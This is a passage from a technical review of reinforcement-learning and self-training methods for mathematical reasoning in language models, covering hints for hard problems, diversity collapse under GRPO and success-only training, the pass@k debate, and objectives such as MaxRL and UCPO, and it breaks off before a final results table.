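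| Average of six mathematics benchmarks | Equal attempts | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

Tong and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems. DeepSeekMath-7B is also the closest case to self-training, because the sampler was a further-trained version of the same model. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B were learning from a model much better at mathematics, so their larger gains are weaker evidence of what a model can achieve with its own attempts.

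The method needs only final answers, not written solutions, but it took about 150 million attempts and 160 days of computing on one A100 GPU. A smaller effort, adding one solution for each missing hard problem to the ordinary dataset, brought little improvement on MATH.

Extra attempts help even less when the success rate is close to zero. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) proposes uneven budgets for reinforcement learning, such as 4 attempts at an easier question and 12 at a harder one instead of 8 at each. For a problem the model solves 1% of the time, going from 8 to 12 attempts raises the chance of at least one success from 7.7% to 11.4%. In *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), which studies visual Sudoku puzzles, 99.7% of DAPO's groups of attempts at the hardest puzzles contained no success, and quadrupling the group size lowered the share of useless groups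 by only half a percentage point.

### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues' method, POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), gives the model the opening of a human-written solution. For each problem that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times, they looked for the shortest opening from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then ran GRPO on an equal mix of the original problems and versions with the opening in the prompt. Unlike STaR, POPE keeps the hint in the prompt during training, and the model never learns to imitate the human text. The model has to apply what it learns from the hinted versions to the original problems.

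| Training | Hard problems, k = 1 | Hard problems, k = 16 | AIME 2025, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| GRPO | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| SFT on opening plus the model's successful continuation | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| GRPO with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| POPE with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

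The hard problems in the table are the ones used for training. Ordinary GRPO made considerable progress on them, which confirms that many weren't impossible, but POPE solved more of them within 16 attempts. Filtered behaviour cloning with the same hints (fourth row) did worse than GRPO without hints and lowered the AIME score below the untrained model's. This version also taught the model to write the human openings, whose style differs from its own, so the filter may not have caused the poor results.

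Qu and colleagues also tested how the skill learned with a hint carries over to solving problems without one. When they told the model not to restate or recompute any of the opening steps given as the hint, it solved more problems with the hint but fewer without it. They conclude that going back over those steps helps the model reach similar points on its own.

Other methods adjust the amount of help during training. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reveals the first part of a reference solution only after all unaided attempts have failed. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) varies how much of the solution it reveals to steer the success rate towards a target, since GRPO learns most when about half the attempts succeed. Like POPE, both need reference solutions. *Teach to Learn* (2026) warns that training with hints can favour solving problems with hints over solving them unaided.

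### Hints inside the trace

Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, use three models. A demonstrator (Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking) works on a problem, and a tutor (Gemini 2.5 Pro) compares its solution with a reference. If the solution is wrong or incomplete, the tutor cuts the trace back to the last useful paragraph and inserts a hint in the demonstrator's style, and the demonstrator continues from there. The first hints only name the next goal. They become more explicit each time the demonstrator fails to advance, and can go as far as carrying out the step where it is stuck. A smaller student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then learns to imitate the finished traces, including the hints.

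Reasoning models often ignore text inserted into their traces. To prevent this, Mahdavi and colleagues blocked the demonstrator from ending its reasoning or using words such as "Wait" and "But" for 200 tokens after each hint. The demonstrator reached an accepted solution on 2,130 of 2,500 competition problems, and 1,362 of the accepted traces contained a hint.

On the AIME papers of 2024 to 2026, the student scored 64.4% after training on the hinted data. It scored 60.6% when trained on all the demonstrator's unedited traces, correct and incorrect, and 59.9% when trained on only the 768 correct ones. On olympiad proofs, marked out of 7, the averages were 1.15, 0.97 and 1.04, in the same order. The filtered set was much smaller than the others, so its result partly reflects the amount of data. Before Mahdavi and colleagues removed 121 traces damaged by the editing process, training on the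 hinted data gave only 61.5% on AIME. The method needs a capable tutor and a reference solution for every problem, although the student works alone after training.

### The model's own wrong answers

*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LTE (learning from trial and error), a method whose hints require neither a human solution nor a stronger model. The model makes eight attempts at a problem. If all fail, it makes eight more with its earlier wrong answers listed in the prompt as answers to avoid. If any of the first attempts ran past the length limit, the prompt also asks for concise reasoning. Correct new attempts replace some of the failures in the group, and GRPO trains the model to produce them from the original prompt, with a correction because they were generated from the prompt with hints.

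Learning to avoid a common wrong answer could help the model find the right one. Suppose the model gives the right answer 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 80% of the time. If it stops giving that wrong answer and the probabilities of its other answers rise in proportion, its success rate rises to 0.01/0.2, or 5%. Its chance of at least one success in eight attempts then rises from 8% to 34%.

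| Average of six mathematics benchmarks, k = 1 | GRPO | GRPO with extra attempts, no hints | LTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.8% | 36.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.0% | 41.7% | 49.0% |

The middle column rules out extra sampling as the explanation. LTE took about 30% longer to train than GRPO, but after five days of training with each method, the larger model still scored 4.6 points higher with LTE. Removing the wrong answers from the prompt lowered its score by 4.5 points, and removing the request for concise reasoning lowered it by 1.8. LTE still needs the stored final answer to check responses, and it suits problems with short answers, because a failed program or a long series of actions is harder to summarise in a hint.

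Tang, Huang and colleagues also tested EvoCoT, a recent method that, like rationalisation, gives the model the correct answer as a hint. It scored below ordinary GRPO on both models, and training with it led to extremely short responses. The researchers suspect that EvoCoT's training script was a poor fit for these models, so this is only weak evidence against showing the answer.

### Learning where to search

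Repeated attempts often follow the same approach with small variations. Labiad and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model to suggest up to ten approaches to a problem, such as a theorem to apply or a diagram to draw. A separate 32-billion-parameter solver, which they didn't train, divided 128 attempts among the suggestions. The smaller model's reward was the solver's success rate with the best suggestion in the list.

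On the 1,000 held-out problems, the solver found a correct answer within 128 attempts for 19.0% of problems without suggestions, 28.9% with suggestions from the untrained small model, and 39.2% with suggestions from that model after training. When each problem was paired with suggestions meant for another, the figure was 23.9%, so most of the benefit came from suggestions specific to the problem. The trained model also helped Llama-3.3-70B, which it had not been trained with, raising its result from 26.2% to 34.3%.

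This search needs known answers during training but no written solutions or stronger teacher. It takes a lot of compute, because each training problem requires 1,024 attempts by the solver and as many calls to a model that judges them. The solver doesn't improve, although its new successes could go into a filtered training set.

### Problems at the edge of ability

A problem can also come within reach because the model has learned to solve easier ones, as in STaR's stage-by-stage progress on addition. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small transformer trained to carry out a chain of simple operations, with a reward only for the right final result. Beyond a certain chain length, the initial gradient is exponentially small. If the training problems have many different lengths, the model learns the short chains first,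 which makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is steady when the lengths increase gradually, but large gaps cause long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. Huang and colleagues saw both patterns when they trained models on multiplication problems with varying numbers of digits.

Qu and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since adding 1,000 easy problems cut GRPO's success rate on the hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%. They blame interference, in which updates favour problems that already earn rewards and hold back progress on the rest. Easy problems may help only if they teach a skill that the hard ones need. In a test with one easy and one hard problem, a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an unrelated one slowed it considerably. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) also supports this explanation, as a model solved 78 of 98 previously unsolved problems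 at least once after it received simpler subproblems built on skills from the verified solutions.

Developers can also choose the difficulty directly. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, using only problems that it currently solved a set number of times in eight attempts. Staying with problems solved three to five times gave 64.5% on the test set, about the same as GRPO without selection (64.4%). Starting with easier problems and moving in stages to those solved two to four times gave 65.9%, but continuing to those solved one to three times lowered the score to 64.1%. The differences were small but in the same direction in all three runs. Sorting the problems just once, from easy to hard, gave 65.2%, so about half of the gain didn't require measuring difficulty repeatedly. The only outside help these curricula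 need is the stored answers, but they can't use a problem while the model fails all eight attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds a few teacher-written solutions for such problems. In each of three rounds, the method samples up to 256 attempts per problem and selects ten problems that the model rarely solves and ten slightly too hard for it to solve. A teacher model writes traces for these 20. The model learns to imitate them and is then trained with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Across five models, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Ordinary RLVR had no teacher, so the gap reflects the added solutions as well as the choice of problems.

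## Why training narrows onto early solutions

A model can get better at its training problems while the range of methods it uses to solve them shrinks. Premature convergence occurs when the model concentrates probability on the first solutions that training finds, before it has explored better or different ones. This is especially a risk in self-training, where the model trains on its own attempts. If the model stops sampling a method, no checker can reward that method, and later rounds can't bring it back.

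### What counts as narrowing

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.5 and by method B with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives a wrong answer (0.4). Exact filtering removes the wrong answer and rescales the rest, so A rises to 0.83 and B to 0.17. A is still five times as likely as B, so the entropy over the three outcomes falls from 1.36 to 0.65 bits only because the model stops giving wrong answers.

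*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates this kind of gain from collapse by grouping only the valid, correct solutions by method. It then calculates an effective number of methods, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the methods' shares, computed with natural logarithms. Two equally common methods give 2, and a single method gives 1. In the example, the number is 1.57 both before and after filtering. Collapse is a substantial drop in this number because training has suppressed methods that initially had non-negligible probability. Output entropy also falls when the model settles on standard wording for each method, but that isn't collapse.

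A single entropy figure can also hide a loss of variety. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2 on its own unfiltered text for nine generations. In samples of equal length, the number of different words fell by 24%. Yet collision entropy, which depends on how often two randomly chosen words are the same, rose by 0.91 bits because the most common words made up a smaller share of the text.

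Overfitting differs from narrowing in that a model overfits when it improves on its training problems without improving on new ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, saw this when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set. Between the fifth pass and the last, its success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed at about 72%. Over the same passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely moved (37.3% to 37.7%), but pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The fall in pass@256 suggests narrowing, although fewer lucky guesses could also explain it. The two problems appeared together here, but a model could overfit without narrowing, by memorising several methods for each training problem, or narrow without overfitting, by dropping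 a method without losing any accuracy.

### How one solution pulls ahead

Collapse comes from how training changes the model's probabilities. Filtering alone doesn't explain it, because once exact filtering has removed the wrong answers, further rounds change nothing.

Assume again that each answer has its own adjustable score, so that the policy gradient for each score is π(R − p), with a success rate p of 0.6. That gives +0.20 for A, +0.04 for B and −0.24 for the wrong answer. The gap between the scores of A and B therefore widens at a rate of

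(0.5 − 0.1)(1 − 0.6) = 0.16

A gains more because the model samples it more often and so rewards it more often. The ratio of A to B is the exponential of the gap, so it grows too. With many small, exact steps, the probabilities develop as follows:

| Success rate | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (start) | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| 90% | 82% | 8% | 11 |
| 99% | 96% | 3% | 33 |
| 100%, by exact filtering | 83% | 17% | 5 |

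This widening happens even without sampling noise, and whether training rewards successes or penalises failures, since both have the same average gradient. It slows as the model fails less often, because the rate contains the factor 1 − p.

Fine-tuning on a fixed set of filtered attempts also widens the gap at first. Each score moves by the difference between its target and its current probability, which is +0.33 for A and +0.07 for B. The fixed target brings the ratio back to 5 if training on the same data continues long enough, but if the round ends early, B has less than its share, and the next round collects its data from that policy.

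Small samples also cause narrowing. If the model trains on four successful attempts, the chance that none of them uses B is (5/6)⁴, or about 48%, and exactly imitating four such attempts would eliminate B. Suppose each round exactly imitates four successes sampled from the previous round's policy. The chance that two random answers use different methods then falls by a quarter per round on average, or by only a fortieth with 40 successes per round. B's share averaged over many runs stays at one-sixth, but each run eventually keeps only one method, which is A five times in six and B one time in six. This random drift continues under success-only training even after the model has mastered a problem, whereas GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group is correct.

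Losing B does no harm on this problem, because A always works, but it can do harm if the model carries its preference for A over to problems that only B can solve. If the chance of trying B on such a problem falls from 10% to 3%, the chance that ten attempts include it at least once falls from 65% to about 26%. Losing variety on problems the model has mastered can therefore lower pass@k on others.

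### Collapse in a policy with 20 outputs

In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) used a policy small enough to observe completely, because nobody can list every solution a language model might write. The policy chose among 20 outputs, three of them correct, and each output had its own score. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, with five random seeds for each.

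| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Which one came to dominate | Remaining entropy among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The most probable, in all five runs | About 16% of the maximum |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The most probable, in all five runs | About 32% of the maximum |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | The first in three runs, each of the others in one | Not stated, but every run collapsed |

The case where all correct outputs start equally likely matters most, because the exact gradient then favours none of them over the others. Some appeared more often than others in the early batches by chance, and training amplified the difference. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high throughout, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the narrowing.

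Lochab and colleagues trace the collapse to an indifferent objective. Every policy that gives only correct answers earns the full reward, whether it uses one solution or all of them, so chance and the sampling process decide between them. Their formula for the expected growth of the gap is the one above in general form: learning rate × advantage × group size × difference in probability. Once a solution's probability is far below one divided by the group size, most groups don't contain it and it rarely receives any reward. Adding a general bonus for entropy kept the three correct outputs more balanced but also moved probability to wrong ones. (Their own training method, which targets the correct outputs only, belongs to the next section.)

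The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its strength in a language model. In a language model, the two methods share many tokens and skills, so training on A may also make B more likely. The toy policy also received 300 updates on a single problem, while a model trained for 20 passes is trained on each problem 20 times.

However, evidence from language models also suggests that training narrows the range of solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) uses tasks with several correct answers that a program can tell apart, so differences in wording don't count as different solutions. In one graph-colouring problem with six valid answers, a model trained with a variant of GRPO became more accurate while its correct answers converged on one of the six. Training substantially reduced the variety of correct solutions across tasks and at three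 model sizes. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studies Countdown, where a program can list every solution, and groups the solutions by their first number and operation. This distinguishes a model that never begins a kind of solution from one that begins it and then goes wrong. The narrowing occurs at the first move, as the title indicates.

### Success-only training against GRPO

Xiong and colleagues tracked entropy and accuracy while training only on successes. RAFT++, their corrected version of RAFT, nearly matched GRPO, finishing 0.2 points behind on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.8 points behind on the smaller Llama model. With the Qwen model, it was about one point behind on MATH-500, slightly behind on Minerva Math, and one point ahead on OlympiadBench.

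RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first and moved away from the starting policy more quickly, but its entropy also fell much faster on both models. Its progress slowed noticeably around iteration 100, as its entropy settled at a low level, while GRPO kept improving and overtook it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a low-entropy policy generates too few different reasoning paths to keep learning, and that training on failed attempts helps preserve exploration.

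Xiong and colleagues also changed the entropy directly, because two curves flattening at about the same time doesn't prove that one causes the other. RAFT++ normally stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20% since sampling, so a token with a probability of 0.5 can reach 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012. DAPO's "clip higher" technique raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%, which gives unlikely tokens in successful attempts more room to grow. With this change, the Llama model's entropy was steadier and RAFT++ did better later in training.

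This is the best evidence in the study that falling entropy slowed learning. It also shows that success-only training can preserve entropy without penalties. However, the comparison covers one model and uses reward on training problems instead of test accuracy. The researchers measured token entropy, not the number of different correct solutions, so the results could partly reflect more uniform wording. Zhu and colleagues found more direct evidence of lost variety in their pass@k curves, where success-only training fell behind the untrained model at large k.

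Incorrect responses don't help in every group. Groups in which every response was wrong harmed plain REINFORCE, and Xiong and colleagues suspect that they produce noisy, misleading gradients. Removing only the groups in which every response was correct helped little, while removing both kinds also made entropy more stable.

### Repeated rounds of self-training

If each round of training slightly narrows the range of solutions a model produces, its progress should eventually stop. In earlier experiments, progress did stop quickly, but the variety of solutions did not always fall.

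*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* reports results for expert iteration with Llama 2 models on GSM8K. Each round sampled 96 solutions per question, removed wrong and duplicate ones, and restarted training from the pretrained model. Accuracy peaked after two rounds when the initial data came from a model fine-tuned on human solutions, and after four or five rounds when no human solutions were used. For the 7-billion-parameter model, greedy accuracy rose from 41% to 48%, and pass@96 also rose, from 72% to 80%.

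Part of the gain in pass@96 is due to a weak baseline. Fine-tuning on the human solutions for half as long gave lower accuracy (36%) but a higher pass@96 (76%). The half-trained model produced 3.7 different correct solutions per training question in 96 attempts, compared with 2.9 for the fully trained model. In this experiment, the narrowing came from long training on a fixed set of human solutions, and the model's own filtered solutions were more varied. The researchers still concluded that the models explored little beyond what they had learned in pretraining.

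*B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer decline. They trained Mistral-7B on MATH for nine rounds of 500 steps, with 32 attempts per problem, starting each round from the previous round's model. Greedy accuracy improved by less and less, and the share of distinct equations among the correct solutions dropped sharply. They also counted the problems for which 32 attempts produced at least a given number of different correct solutions. This count rose at first and then fell. By the end, pass@32 was close to that of a model fine-tuned only on the original dataset.

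When Zeng and colleagues added a second model to score every reasoning step, the variety of equations stopped declining. They suggest that step scores favour good solutions of different kinds, whereas selecting by the final answer alone favours similar ones. The result at least shows that the choice of filter affects how much variety remains.

Restarting from the pretrained model and removing duplicates may explain why expert iteration kept its pass@96. A restart prevents small shifts in the weights from accumulating directly, and removing duplicates stops a common solution from counting many times. But the two studies also differed in models, problems and number of rounds, and neither isolated the effect of these choices.

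### Which training stage removes variety

Modern models usually pass through several kinds of training, and the loss can occur in any of them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 checkpoints from Olmo 3, a family of open models, all of them versions with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" models learned from 2.3 million reasoning traces by two teacher models, while the "Instruct" models continued from the first Think checkpoint with data from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The "RL-Zero" models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety:

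| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Imitating two teachers removed far more variety than reinforcement learning did. Moving to broader data recovered a median of 40% of the variety the Think models had lost in SFT, which suggests that the data mattered as well as the training method. On a story-writing task, the Think model's stories became more alike in meaning even though their vocabulary became much more varied, so word choice didn't reveal the loss.

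Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison on correct answers only. On mathematics, 57–64% of the decline remained, so more than half was real narrowing. The remaining share was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 38% on one set of short programming tasks and under 10% on another. It would be zero in the example with methods A and B, because exact filtering removes only mistakes there.

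The remaining variety is useful for majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers and helps only if the attempts make different mistakes. On an algebra test, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49% with one attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied as the Think model's, and voting over 16 attempts added 15 points to its score, compared with 7 for the Think model.

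These results apply only indirectly to filtered behaviour cloning, because the SFT data came from other models. The researchers also removed the reasoning traces before measuring variety, so two different derivations followed by the same explanation would look alike. The RL-Zero models may have kept more variety partly because they had changed less, given that they scored 50–61% on GSM8K and the final Think model scored 93%. The results still show that imitating a narrow dataset can cause severe narrowing without any reinforcement learning, and a filter that keeps a few similar successes per problem creates such a dataset.

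### Lost ability or fewer lucky guesses

Researchers disagree about what a falling pass@k means. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the dispute in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It grew out of work by Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions when both get enough attempts. They inferred that all the correct reasoning paths already exist in the base model, and that training makes some of them more likely but narrows the model's overall range.

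Wen and colleagues object that pass@k also counts right answers from wrong reasoning. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. A base model that spreads its answers widely may therefore score well at large k without being able to solve the problem, and training that makes it more consistent would remove these lucky guesses.

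They tested this with CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct. A smaller reasoning model judged the traces, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with DAPO beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. The result undermines the claim that RLVR only reduces a model's range, but it depends on the judge. Incomplete reasoning counts as wrong, so a base model may lose credit for a sound solution that skips steps. The measure also requires only one valid solution per problem, so it can't detect when a model loses one method but can still solve the problem with another.

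*Steepest Paths First* (2026) shows that the choice of baseline also matters. It counts how many of 50 hard problems a model solves with accepted reasoning in 192 attempts. With the "thinking" phase switched off, the untrained model solved 5 and the trained model solved 26. With thinking on, they solved 25 and 30. Training therefore raised the number solved without thinking to about the level the untrained model could already reach with thinking. The count without thinking hardly changed between training steps 40 and 100, so later training neither extended nor reduced the range of problems the model could solve without thinking on this test.

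The evidence for a real loss comes from tracking individual problems. Chen and colleagues identified the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The model began to solve some of them early in training, but over time it lost the ability to solve a larger number that it had previously been able to solve. After 20 passes with REINFORCE, pass@256 had fallen from 78.5% to 68.7% on OlympiadBench and from 80.9% to 72.4% on Minerva Math. Chance explains some of the gains and losses on individual problems, since a model can fail 256 times in a row on a problem it is able to solve.

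Their explanation is that most updates go to problems that no longer need them. The value of a small increase in a problem's success rate p, measured by pass@k, is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 256, this is about 198 when p is 0.001 and practically zero when p is 1/8. One success in eight attempts therefore suggests that more training on a problem won't raise its pass@256. Training continues on it anyway, concentrating probability further on early solutions. Problems solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% of the training weight at the start of the run to 64% by the end.

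Chen and colleagues tested this by restricting which problems contributed updates. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on both harder benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop tended to grow with the number of successes. Xiong and colleagues found all-wrong groups harmful, but the two studies measured different things. Penalising wrong answers without rewarding right ones spreads probability over other answers, which can disturb training for single-attempt accuracy while still raising the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts.

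It can also produce more lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues checked only final answers, so their results don't rule out Wen and colleagues' explanation. Repeating the restricted training with a check on the reasoning would help separate the two explanations. This objection applies less to experiments that count distinct correct solutions, because a guess that happens to match one stored answer can't produce several valid graph colourings.

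Studies also disagree partly because they examine models at different points in training. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 continued to climb. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning straight from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT on the same questions came first, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@k at larger k. SFT may have already taught the model the reference solutions, making it less necessary for the model to find its own.

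*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an account that fits both gains and losses in pass@k. Training mostly improves performance on easy problems, because the model relies on features it already has. When the model does learn to solve hard problems, it forgets how to solve some easy ones. This forgetting hides the gains in a heavily trained subject, but the model forgets less in other subjects, so pass@k can rise there. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that concentrating probability helps on easy problems, but that training needs to preserve entropy on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

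## Methods that preserve several solutions

Researchers have tried to prevent narrowing by changing the training data, the objective, the way the model explores, or the finished weights. Most of their methods raise pass@k, and some do so without lowering pass@1. Few experiments compare against filtered behaviour cloning, because most of the methods modify GRPO and use it as the baseline.

### One copy of each solution

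Suppose again that a model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.5 and by method B with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives a wrong answer. In 100 attempts it produces about 50 correct traces with A and 10 with B, so imitating all of them gives A five times the weight of B. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues introduced rejection sampling fine-tuning, which keeps only one correct trace for each distinct list of equations. If all traces by one method share their equations, this leaves one trace per method, and the model learns to use A and B equally often.

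Removing duplicates can't help if B never appears. B is missing from a set of four attempts 66% of the time, but almost never from a set of 100. The result also depends on how the software recognises duplicates. Comparing only the equations ignores differences in wording, but comparing them literally would still treat 4 × 6 = 24 and 6 × 4 = 24 as different solutions.

The evidence that removing duplicates preserves variety is indirect. Llama 2 maintained its pass@96 during expert iteration, but this may be due to the restarts rather than the removal of duplicates.

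### Giving hard problems more weight

In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) reward groups of attempts. A group of k attempts receives a reward of 1 if at least one of them is correct, and every attempt in the group, including the incorrect ones, receives the group's advantage. To reduce noise, the method averages over all the groups that the sampled attempts could form.

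With 2 correct attempts out of 8 and k = 4, 55 of the 70 possible groups contain a success. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +0.52 and each incorrect one about −0.17, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. With 5 correct attempts, every group of four contains a success, so all groups receive the same reward and the model isn't updated on that problem.

Chen, Qin and colleagues argue that a pass@k reward encourages a model to produce k different candidates. But the model samples its attempts independently, so pass@k on a single problem depends only on the success rate p. A model that always uses method A scores the same as one that alternates between A and B, if the two models succeed equally often. The objective can preserve variety only indirectly, by ending training on a problem once the model solves it fairly often.

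In Chen, Qin and colleagues' experiments, pass@k kept improving and pass@1 did not fall. But when Lochab and colleagues tested the method on three models, average pass@1 was 4.7 to 6.7 points lower than with GRPO. The results may differ because Chen, Qin and colleagues started from a model that had already been through ordinary RLVR. Dropping a problem with 5 successes in 8 attempts also leaves considerable room to improve single-attempt accuracy. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points to conflicts between problems as another cause. Optimizing pass@k puts more weight on some problems, and updates that help with these can hurt performance on others.

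Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, combine all values of k. Their method, MaxRL, aims to maximise log p, which can be written as a series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Since (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail, the gradient of log p is the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, a third that of pass@3, and so on. MaxRL averages ∇log π over the successes among N attempts, and Tajwar and colleagues prove that this average equals, in expectation, the sum of the first N terms. More attempts therefore bring MaxRL closer to maximising log p, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

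In this form, MaxRL is filtered behaviour cloning with fresh samples, one update per batch and equal weight for every solved problem. The version that Tajwar and colleagues tested also penalises failures, because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by that mean. With 2 successes in 8 samples, the advantages are +3 for each success and −1 for each failure. These are 1.73 times GRPO's advantages, so within a group the two methods differ only in step size. Across problems, MaxRL gives more weight than GRPO to those with low success rates.

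The method was tested on mazes with a tiny transformer and on GSM8K with a 360-million-parameter model trained for 50 passes through the training set. PKPO also trains for pass@k, with k = 16.

| Training | Mazes, k = 1 | Mazes, k = 256 | GSM8K, k = 1 | GSM8K, k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 48.8% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.2% | 54.0% | 31.1% | 51.6% |
| PKPO | 74.5% | 77.9% | 30.7% | 75.9% |
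| MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.3% | 33.2% | 83.4% |

MaxRL beat PKPO even at pass@16, which PKPO was maximising. On GSM8K, MaxRL learned more slowly than GRPO at first but overtook it after about 30 passes. With two larger Qwen3 models, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1, and its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the untrained model's in seven of eight comparisons.

In the table, the maze results are more convincing than the GSM8K results because the path is itself the answer, so the checker can't accept a lucky guess at a number. Some of the GSM8K successes are probably guesses, since such a small model had 1,024 attempts. Tajwar and colleagues also found that GRPO pushed training problems towards being always solved or never solved, while MaxRL left many that the model solved only some of the time. This shows that MaxRL kept more problems solvable, but not that it preserved several methods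 for each. They cite rejection sampling fine-tuning as a related approach but don't include it as a baseline, although that comparison would have shown how much the penalties for failures contributed.

### Giving rare solutions more weight

Pass@k training and MaxRL both multiply the ordinary gradient for a problem by a number that depends on its success rate. On a problem with methods A and B, A therefore still pulls ahead. Lochab and colleagues' Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO) changes the balance between the solutions themselves. Let q be the distribution of the model's correct responses and u the uniform distribution over all correct responses. UCPO maximises

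log p − τ KL(u ‖ q)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from u and is zero only when they are equal. For any τ above zero, the best policy gives only correct responses and gives each of them equally often. Lochab and colleagues justify this target partly by its robustness. If some change in the task made method A useless, a policy that used A 83% of the time would keep a success rate of 17%, while one that used both equally would keep 50%.

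The gradient is a weighted sum of ∇log π over the correct responses, with weights

(1 − τ)q(y) + τu(y)

Assume once more that each method has its own adjustable score. The two objectives then change the scores as follows, with the plain success rate for comparison:

| Objective | Change in A's score | Change in B's score | Change in A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | +0.20 | +0.04 | +0.16 |
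| MaxRL | +0.33 | +0.07 | +0.27 |
| UCPO, τ = 0.2 | +0.27 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| UCPO, τ = 0.5 | +0.17 | +0.23 | −0.07 |

MaxRL makes both correct methods more likely but increases A's lead. UCPO reduces the lead once the success rate exceeds 1 − τ. At the present success rate of 60%, it does so only if τ is above 0.4. With τ = 0.2, A's lead grows until the success rate reaches 80% and then shrinks.

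In practice, Lochab and colleagues apply these weights to GRPO's advantages. They keep the total advantage of the correct attempts the same but give more of it to the less probable ones. In the example, this slows the growth of A's lead to 1 − τ times its rate under GRPO but doesn't reverse it, because GRPO's penalties for failures already raise both scores. When every attempt is correct, GRPO's advantages are zero, so there is nothing to redistribute. The practical method therefore delays collapse, but it pushes less directly toward equal shares than the objective does.

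They trained three models on about 10,000 competition problems and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks:

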